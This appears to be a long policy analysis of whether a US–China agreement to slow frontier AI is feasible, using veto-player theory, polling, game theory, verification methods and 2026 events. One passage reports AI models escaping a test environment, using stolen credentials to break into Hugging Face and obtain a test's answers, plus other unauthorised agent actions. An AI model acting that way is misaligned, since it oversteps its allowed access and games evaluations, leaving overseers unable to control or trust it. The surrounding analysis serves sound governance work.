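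In the example, the status quo is no compulsory wait. Suppose each actor judges an outcome only by how far it is from its preferred number of days. The White House, which wants 10 days, would prefer any wait shorter than 20 days to none. The Chinese leadership, which wants 15, would accept anything under 30. Both would accept only a wait of less than 20 days, and the White House would reject the 25 days that the weighted mean predicts.

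If the White House moved from 10 to 60 days, the mean would rise to 39 days. But China would still refuse anything above 30, so the winset would grow by only 10 days. Congress, at 45 days, would accept any wait on the scale, so persuading it to want more would not change the winset if the other two did not move. The public, labs and chip makers have no veto in this example and can affect the result only by influencing someone who has one.

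The veto players depend on the type of measure. A president can issue an executive order alone, within the limits of existing law. A statute needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would also have formal vetoes over how the agreement operates.

A veto player may accept terms it dislikes in exchange for something else. Amodei wants coordination with China but opposes selling it advanced chips. George Chen, a consultant whom Forlini quotes, says Xi resents American efforts to contain Chinese AI. Easier access to chips might therefore persuade China to accept a longer wait, but it could also reduce congressional support for the agreement. A scale that measures only days leaves out such trades, so an analyst should list the other issues that negotiators might include in the deal.

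### Negotiating abroad and at home

Robert Putnam's 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* describes international negotiation as a *two-level game*. Governments negotiate with one another, and each also needs approval at home from those who can ratify or block the result. A country's *win-set* contains every agreement that could gain this approval, and a deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

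A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can credibly say that the legislature will accept nothing more. If it is too small, though, a deal may be impossible. Putnam also distinguishes a government that breaks its word by choice from one that fails to deliver because it cannot get approval at home.

The Kyoto Protocol is an example of this. Approving a treaty in the US Senate takes two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate agreement that required new cuts from rich countries without new commitments from developing ones, or that would seriously harm the US economy. The protocol, adopted that December, set no emissions limits for developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed it but never submitted it to the Senate. The unanimous vote was therefore a warning, before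 the final negotiations, that such an agreement was outside the American win-set.

The United States helped negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and President Clinton signed it in 1996. In October 1999 the Senate rejected it, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. Ratification needed 67 votes, so even a simple majority would not have been enough. Polls that year found that about four in five Americans supported the treaty.

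A treaty on frontier AI would face the same rule. Suppose senators were ranked from most to least favourable, and the 67th wanted a wait of only five days. By the earlier reasoning, that senator would reject a wait of ten days or more, whatever the average member of Congress preferred. Democrats have won control of Congress (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), which changes who leads the Senate, but a treaty would almost certainly still need Republican votes.

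A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by joining an agreement without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, but his successor announced the following year that the United States would withdraw. Joining this way is easier, but it may make an agreement less likely to last.

China's domestic constraints are harder to observe because much of the bargaining happens inside the Communist Party. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. One would expect this if the two countries' win-sets (the agreements each could get approved at home) overlap only a little.

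### What AI polls measure

Campaigners often cite opinion polls as evidence that a pause could happen. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* cites almost 70 per cent support for a pause and over 60 per cent for an international treaty banning artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). These polls are some evidence against the claim that voters would never tolerate a pause. But the Senate rejected the test ban even though public support for it was at least as high.

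Polls also measure different things depending on their wording. The most neutral questions ask about pace. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent chose "too quickly", 19 per cent "about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly", while 16 per cent were unsure. In late September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults and found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the share choosing "too quickly" as 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans. These results show unease about the pace of AI in both parties, but neither question mentioned a policy or its costs.

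Other questions make respondents choose between two approaches. *Americans to business* (Axios, 2025) reports that 77 per cent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and "get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23 per cent wanted fast development, even if that led to mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Most voters therefore chose caution even when the question mentioned China. But words such as "careful" and "mistakes" favour the cautious answer, and neither question offered development that was both fast and safe. People who want companies to be careful also may not support a law that stops them.

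Support for a pause is less clear. Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These shares total well over 100 per cent, so many people must have supported both policies, although a government could not pursue both at once.

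The institute reported that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure combines a permanent ban with a conditional delay, so it overstates support for the ban alone. The institute also campaigns for a ban, which is a reason to read its questions carefully. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for slowing development is probably firmer than support for pausing it.

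None of these results shows what voters would give up for a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. But people can call several aims important without ranking them. It would be better to ask people whether they would still support a limit if it lowered the value of their pension or let Chinese companies catch up.

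### Support and salience

In the scoring formula, a poll about pace or pauses is evidence of the public's position, and salience is a separate input. High support can coexist with low salience because agreeing with a pollster requires no sacrifice, while voting on AI can mean giving up a candidate the voter prefers on other issues. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. The distinction between support and salience may also help explain the defeat of the test ban, since senators could oppose a popular treaty if few voters would punish them for it.

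People pay more attention to AI when it affects them locally. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres featured prominently in major races before the midterms. In a 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area, including 31 per cent who were strongly opposed. A politician could respond by restricting where companies build data centres without limiting what AI they train. Intense opposition to data centres is therefore weak evidence of pressure for an international agreement.

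Neither party yet has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither, although 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, thinks whichever party convinces the public that it has the right approach could benefit. But if one party championed a slowdown, voters in the other might turn against it.

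Pollsters can measure salience more directly by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. They can also ask whether a voter would reject an otherwise preferred candidate over AI. Donations and calls to legislators are even better evidence, because they take money or effort. Legislators respond to what they think voters want, which may differ from what voters tell pollsters. An analyst should therefore also interview legislators' staff.

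## Would rival states keep an agreement to limit AI?

Even if the Senate, the labs and the Chinese leadership all accept an agreement, each government can keep reconsidering whether it would do better by cheating. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to examine that question before anyone signs.

### Two views of the same race

Suppose the United States and China can each restrain AI development or race. Using invented numbers, each gets a payoff of 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1, although both would have preferred 3.

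The payoff of 5 assumes that the winner can control what it builds. Suppose instead that both governments see a 60 per cent chance that racing ends in a disaster worth 0 to everyone. The expected payoffs from racing then fall to 40 per cent of their earlier values:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if the winner stays in control | 5 | 1 |
| Race, with a 60% chance of disaster | 2 | 0.4 |

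The dilemma has become an *assurance game*, in which each side wants to restrain itself if the other will and to race if the other won't. A government that thinks its rival will comply with probability q should restrain itself if 3q is at least 2q + 0.4(1 − q), so q must be at least about 29 per cent. In this example, the dilemma becomes an assurance game when the perceived chance of disaster passes 40 per cent, because 60 per cent of 5 is 3.

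Public statements rarely show which game a government thinks it is in. In the July 2026 statement described in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, AI company staff say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is true in both games. The games differ in whether a country would still race if it could see that its rival had stopped. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. A player in an assurance game would have the same preference, but Amodei doesn't decide US policy.

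The two sides may also disagree about the risk. If only Washington thinks disaster is likely, Beijing still expects to gain by cheating, and the agreement needs as much enforcement as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, expect that China's position may change as its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Such evidence would probably persuade Beijing more than American warnings, which it can dismiss as an attempt to hold China back.

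In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely could if China refused a deal. Amodei opposes a unilateral pause, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). A unilateral pause would show sincerity only if it meant giving up more than an insincere government would. A two-week pause would prove little, and a seven-month pause would use up the whole American lead by Finke's estimate.

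### How long can cheating stay hidden?

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, rivals can cooperate if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Let T be the payoff from cheating on a rival that complies, R the payoff from mutual restraint and P the payoff when both race. The *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a government values a payoff one period from now relative to the same payoff today. It is lower for impatient governments, and for those that expect the agreement to collapse soon anyway.

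Suppose each side complies until it catches the other cheating, and then races for good. A government that always complies gets R in every period:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If its cheating goes unseen for k periods, it gets T during those periods and P in every later one:

T(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏP / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δᵏ(T − P), which rearranges to:

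δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, the agreement holds if cheating stays hidden for six periods but fails if it stays hidden for seven. Complying is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it stays hidden for six periods and 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven.

Small changes in the assumptions move this limit a long way:

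| Assumption changed | Longest concealment the agreement survives |
|---|---|
| None | 6 periods |
| More patient governments (δ = 0.95) | 13 periods |
| Less patient governments (δ = 0.8) | 3 periods |
| A larger prize for cheating (T = 9) | 2 periods |
| A very large prize (T = 21) | 1 period |

If the prize is above 21, the agreement fails even when inspectors catch every violation after a single period. Downs and colleagues found the same pattern for tariffs. An analyst also has to say how long a period is. If a period is a month, inspectors have half a year to find a violation. But a government with a monthly δ of 0.9 values a payoff a year away at only 28 per cent of the same payoff today, which implies that it expects the race to end soon.

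### A lead that punishment can't undo

The formula assumes that once a cheater is caught, the states go back to racing on equal terms. Critics of AI agreements object that a single violation might give the cheater a permanent lead, for example if its AI began improving itself faster than any rival could match. Later punishment would then be useless. If a state expects to do at least as well after being caught as it would by complying, compliance isn't worthwhile for it, however patient it is.

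This objection is stronger the more likely a violation is to secure a permanent lead. In the example, suppose a violation has some chance of securing the payoff of 5 for ever, and otherwise leads back to the even race. The agreement survives if that chance is up to 44 per cent when inspectors catch the cheating after one period, up to 31 per cent when they need three periods, and only up to 6 per cent when they need six. Fast detection therefore matters even more if a permanent lead is possible.

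An agreement could set the limit far below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, so that a cheater would have to exceed it by a wide margin to gain a decisive advantage. The MIRI draft does this, although the margin shrinks as training methods improve.

Another reply is that governments can stop a violation instead of punishing it afterwards. In a discussion of Amodei's earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, one reader asked whether training powerful AI wouldn't remain resource-intensive, observable and possible to disrupt for decades. If so, rivals could sabotage a forbidden training run before it finished. But a threat to attack data centres in a nuclear-armed country isn't very credible. Finke mentions a less violent version from the technical literature, in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. No such system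 exists, so Finke assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation may deter a small violation, but it is unlikely to deter one that could give a state a permanent lead.

A state's incentive to cheat also depends on what it expects to gain. A developer might not be able to control an AI powerful enough to settle the contest between two superpowers, and a government that believed this would have little reason to start a secret project. The objection that a rival would cheat is strongest when the rival is confident it could align such an AI and expects its lead to last.

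### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how each side could find out where the other's AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether the model a country submits for testing is the one it uses. They assume that well-resourced governments will try to cheat. Their assessments of the main methods vary widely:

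| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Could start at once, given access to data centres |
| Chips report their own location | The same, from a distance | Needs new or added hardware that resists tampering |
| Limits on data entering and leaving groups of chips | The chips run existing models instead of joining a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology, and physical access |
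| A secure processor attached to each chip | The chip is doing the declared work | One version could take under two years to design and test |
| Repeating part of the declared work | The records are accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | A wide range of violations | Strong precedent |

Most of the methods they cover need years of research first. They still conclude that verifying many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. Showing that no chips took part in a forbidden training run is harder than locating them, since a cheater could spread the run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

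The conclusion assumes "substantial political will", which Scher and Thiergart define as committed support from key decision-makers. Their findings therefore bear on whether governments that wanted an agreement could police it, but they aren't evidence that governments will want one. The two questions are connected because each side must grant more access when verification technology is less capable, and suspicious governments are especially reluctant to grant access. Governments would have to concede less if the tools were better, but in September 2026 Leicht and Singer still described the science of verification as nascent.

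Muhammad Amir is more pessimistic in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. He argues that nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor, because data, algorithms, computing power and talent are spread across the world economy. He adds that the Chinese chip maker SMIC was producing advanced chips within a year of tighter American controls. The SMIC example weighs more against export controls, which are imposed without China's consent, than against an agreement that would put inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as American ones. His point about algorithms is harder to answer, because a camera can't detect that a researcher has found a better training method.

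### Few members or modest limits

The economist Scott Barrett has studied the same problem with many countries instead of two, mainly for environmental treaties. A simplified version of his model has ten identical countries. A country that shows restraint loses 25 but brings a benefit of 10 to every country, including itself. If all ten showed restraint, each would gain a net 75.

Three members gain 5 each. If one leaves, restraint is no longer worthwhile for the other two, so they stop and the leaver loses its 5. All three therefore have a reason to stay. A fourth member would gain 15 by staying but 30 by leaving, because the other three would continue their restraint without it. The treaty therefore stays at three members out of ten. Barrett concludes that negotiators usually have to choose between a treaty that requires a lot of a few countries and one that requires little of many. He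 also points to ways to avoid this choice, such as the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members.

For AI the choice is less stark than for climate, since very few countries can train frontier models and a treaty between the right two would cover most of the activity. Amodei has proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and restrict adversaries' access to them. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that an engineered pathogen or an AI out of control would not stop at the coalition's borders. A closed coalition can also have strict rules and still fail to slow the race, because its main competitor stays outside. For this reason, Lifland argues that a slowdown lasting many years, which he thinks safety requires, needs a deal with China.

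### Terms for leaving

Governments are more willing to join an agreement they can leave. Finke argues that the option to leave matters especially for AI, because a state's view of the risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in other fields, and a state that cannot leave legally is more likely to cheat. He proposes four tests for any condition that would relax the limits, given here roughly in his order of priority. The condition should track the real level of risk, leave states enough sovereignty, be possible to check unambiguously, and have worked in earlier treaties.

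A fixed end date for the agreement is easy to check and has good precedent, but it will arrive whether or not AI has become safe. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might disagree with it about which risks count or how cautious to be, and would see its verdict as a limit on their sovereignty.

An end date also weakens the incentive to comply. The threat of future punishment deters less as the end approaches, and in the last period of a prisoner's dilemma no later punishment is possible. Each side can foresee this and may start cheating earlier. Finke notes that developers confident that the limits will expire might legally spend the final months preparing for a burst of training. He recommends a fixed term followed by conditions that a new organisation sets, which partly avoids the problem because nobody knows in advance when the limits will end. The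 problem is smaller in an assurance game because a government that fears the technology does not want to race even on the last day.

Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice if it wants to leave early. He imagines an outsider suddenly acquiring enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 agreements in a study he cites, and is a third of the notice the MIRI draft requires.

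The two drafts protect against different dangers. A short notice period reassures a member that fears an outsider, but it gives the remaining members less time to respond when a major power withdraws. They can accept this only if they have kept enough capacity to restart quickly. An open withdrawal is still safer for them than a secret violation, because they can start responding the day it is announced.

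### Can trade pressure hold China to a deal?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual deal.

Suppose a pause would freeze the United States' current lead over China, so that mutual restraint is worth only 2 to China and 4 to the United States. With the other figures in the formula unchanged, the United States would keep complying even if cheating could stay hidden for 13 periods, but China would keep complying only if cheating could stay hidden for no more than two. The side that is behind therefore needs much closer inspection, which it is likely to resent.

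Trade pressure can help: if throttling trade lowered China's payoff after detection from 1 to 0, the limit would rise from two periods to four. Better terms would raise it further. If the agreement increased the value of restraint to China from 2 to 3, for instance by sharing the benefits of existing AI, the limit would be six periods without any trade threat. These figures are invented, so they don't prove that concessions work better than threats, but they are a reason to estimate the cost of both before choosing. That estimate should reflect that a threat used to get a state to sign has to stay in place afterward to keep it complying.

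It is doubtful that the United States could keep up such a threat. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption was already shaping American policy and giving Beijing leverage. CEPA's *US Chips and China a Confusing Cocktail* reports that a Supreme Court ruling has since limited the president's power to impose certain tariffs, and suggests that export controls could become more important as a result. Controls on chips can both help and hinder an agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must accept monitoring. But if the controls also keep China in second place, they make a bargain less attractive to China, whose consent matters most.

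### A pact without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks that the two countries need not agree on values or on a general speed limit, because neither benefits from losing control of AI or from a catastrophic biological attack. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests. If the signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards were being developed, both countries would slow or stop specified development work. She concedes that perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and ensure that each country is better off complying.

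Wagman spent years fighting money laundering and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses countries against common standards. The task force publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses, and banks then treat their transactions with more suspicion. This works without trust, but the pressure falls most heavily on smaller economies that need access to foreign banks. An AI pact would have to restrain the world's two largest economies.

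Experiments by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg support her emphasis on agreeing on a clear trigger. Groups of volunteers had to contribute enough money to avert a shared loss. They usually succeeded when they knew exactly how much was needed and failed when they knew only a range. Nobody knows at what capability AI becomes uncontrollable, so rivals left to judge for themselves may each wait too long. An agreed numerical trigger gives them something definite to coordinate on, even if it's set in the wrong place, but they would still lack the certainty about the danger itself that the successful groups had.

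Several of Wagman's warning signs are also hard to see from outside a company. A rival might detect a jump in chip use, but it could hardly observe the share of research that AI performs. A pact that takes effect later is also easier to sign than to keep, because neither side gives up anything at signing. When the warning signs appear, AI is advancing unusually fast, so each side has the most to gain by continuing.

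### Amodei's ranking of possible agreements

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei makes global coordination the third step of his plan, after embedded evaluators in AI companies and coordination among democracies. He ranks possible agreements with rival governments, from bans on narrow dangerous uses to a full pause. AsiaOne reports that in December he put the chance of China joining a global pause at "very low", "but we should try". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he also doubts a joint halt would last and prefers measures such as national regulation, chip export controls and limits on *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

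The order looks right when judged by the temptation to cheat. A nuclear power would give up little by accepting a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. If cheating on the ban were worth 3.5, complying 3 and having no ban 2, the agreement would hold even if cheating could stay hidden for ten periods, at the same δ of 0.9. A full pause, with cheating worth 9, would hold if cheating could stay hidden for two. Recent diplomacy also fits this order. The September summit between Trump and Xi produced a communication line for AI emergencies, but García Herrero (2026) saw no sign that either side intended to slow down in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*.

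An emergency line is even easier to keep than a narrow ban, because it helps each side whatever the other does. Amir recommends starting with limits of this kind, including a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force. That example is less convincing because, as Amir notes, AI compresses military decisions from hours into minutes, so a commander who fears a faster opponent has a reason to remove the human.

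The order changes if the proposals are judged by how easily each side can see violations. A narrow ban would be hard to check because the same general-purpose model can help with vaccines and with pathogens, and a small team can misuse it in secret. The Soviet Union hid most of its biological weapons programme for well over a decade, which could exceed even a ten-period limit. A full pause that switched off large data centres would be easier to check than a narrow ban or a compute cap, because inspectors would not have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. It would lose much of this advantage if existing models kept running, as they would under the MIRI draft, because inspectors would then have to distinguish running a model from training one.

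A narrow ban may be the easiest agreement to sign but do little to prepare for a larger one. If neither government can verify that the other is complying, years of apparent compliance give neither much reason for confidence. Counting each other's AI chips, or giving advance notice of large training runs, would not restrict anyone's research at first, but it would let each government check the other's statements repeatedly with little effort. Both would also learn how long it takes to discover a false statement.

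## How quickly can political feasibility change?

Scores and payoffs describe what actors want at one moment, but actors sometimes change their positions within months. In August 2025 Amodei favoured slowing AI only slightly, if at all, but thirteen months later he wanted the whole industry to slow down. Political scientists have several explanations for why policy can stay the same for decades and then change suddenly, and each implies something different for forecasters to watch for.

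### Policy windows

For his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that three processes run largely independently of one another. Officials notice problems, often because of an accident or a new statistic. Specialists develop proposals, which may circulate for years without a sponsor. Elections and shifts in the national mood change what politicians want to do.

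A *policy window* opens when an event lets someone connect a problem, a proposal and a political motive. It usually closes soon, because people lose interest or officials feel they have done enough. There is rarely time to design a policy before then, so the proposals that succeed tend to be ones already written.

### Long stability and short bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took the term *punctuated equilibrium* from evolutionary biology for their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They argue that a small group of officials and companies often controls an issue for years, helped by a favourable public image. Such a group controlled American nuclear power after the Second World War. In the late 1960s and 1970s, critics drew attention to safety and took the issue to courts, state governments and other congressional committees, and the group lost control.

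Jones and Baumgartner later found the same pattern in public spending. Most yearly budget changes are tiny and a few are enormous, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would produce. A forecaster who extrapolates from ordinary years will therefore be right nearly every year but will miss the rare large changes, which matter most.

### Hidden preferences and thresholds

The economist Timur Kuran studied revolutions that surprised almost everyone, including their participants. He argues that people under social pressure hide what they want, so a government can look secure while most citizens privately oppose it. Once a few people speak out, others find it safer to join them. In a survey a few months after the East German government fell, 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5 per cent said they had expected it.

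In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much the size of a protest can depend on one person. Suppose each of 100 people will join a protest once a certain number of others, the person's *threshold*, have joined. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the protest would end with one participant, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, a change no opinion poll could detect.

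### Two nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation two days later. Government experts drafted two conventions in Vienna that summer, building on guidelines the IAEA had already published. States adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The first, which entered into force in October, requires a state to warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the second covers emergency help.

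The Fukushima accident of March 2011 led to no comparable treaty. IAEA members adopted a voluntary action plan that September. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have pushed countries to upgrade older reactors. The United States opposed it, and in February 2015 the parties adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

Both accidents frightened governments and involved the same technology and the same agency. But the 1986 conventions committed states only to sharing information and offering help, while the Swiss amendment would have made many of them pay for changes to their plants. Two cases can't prove a rule, but they fit the earlier finding that deep agreements are harder to make. After a shock, an AI agreement on reporting accidents is therefore much more likely to come quickly than one on stopping development.

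### From "just not possible" to 12 September

In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a podcast interview published by Stripe co-founder John Collison on 6 August 2025, Amodei said he did not advocate a pause and thought one was "just not possible". He said that rival countries would keep building AI and that even slight restrictions faced opposition backed by trillions of dollars of capital. He would accept 9 per cent economic growth instead of 10 in exchange for insurance against AI's dangers. By June 2026 he was instead telling ABC News that a pause would need the agreement of all countries and labs (Good Morning America, 2026).

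The shock came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and reached the open internet. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, links this breach to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement that lab employees published on 28 July. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the statement was not simply a revolt by staff against their employers.

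OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called these pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Each pause followed a failure at the company itself, and none depended on what a rival did.

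On 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause. He quoted each company's earlier promise to stop under certain conditions, such as Meta's 2025 pledge to halt development if a model reached a critical level of risk that Meta could not reduce. He warned that the Senate would act if the companies did not, and by early September he was pushing for a compulsory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. The New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter asking the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify.

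Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, the leaders of four labs endorsed slowing down (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct at 7 p.m.

Amodei said he changed his mind because AI is playing a growing role in building its successors, and because the Hugging Face breach suggested to him that a more capable group of AI agents could cause a catastrophe. He also argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

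He went from accepting a slight slowdown to demanding a substantial one, but he did not come to support a pause, which he still called infeasible in November. His change therefore does not show that a pause went from impossible to possible in a year.

The whole industry did not agree either. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each lab should set its own pace, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said market forces made new laws unnecessary (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Leicht and Singer point out that a single major developer outside the consensus could leave the world at almost as much risk as before.

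### What governments agreed to

The White House and Congress shifted their positions less than the labs did. Three days after the endorsements, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its advantage over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed later in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. The agreement closely resembles the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents but is vaguer. It was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and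 competition*, 2026).

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). But the accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026), and Basu summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). In December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline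 for external auditor*, 2026).

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) adds that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

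Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips earlier that week. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

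### Words, voluntary steps and binding limits

These events differ in how much they constrain anyone. Statements are easy to take back. A voluntary step changes what a company or government does, but that company or government can stop at any time. A binding limit has legal force.

| Event in 2026 | Kind | Effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement, July | Words | None |
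| Training pauses, August to October | Voluntary step | Some training stopped for weeks |
| Sanders's call for a pause and ban, August and September | Words | None |
| Lab leaders' endorsements, September | Mostly words | Anthropic and OpenAI promised access for outside evaluators |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Voluntary step | None |
| White House Accord, September | Voluntary step | Internal controls and audits |
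| Paris Call, November | Voluntary step | Testing "where appropriate" |
| US restrictions on chip exports, November | Binding limit | Less computing power for China |
| Shenzhen understanding, November | Words | None |
| Guterres's appeal, November | Words | None |

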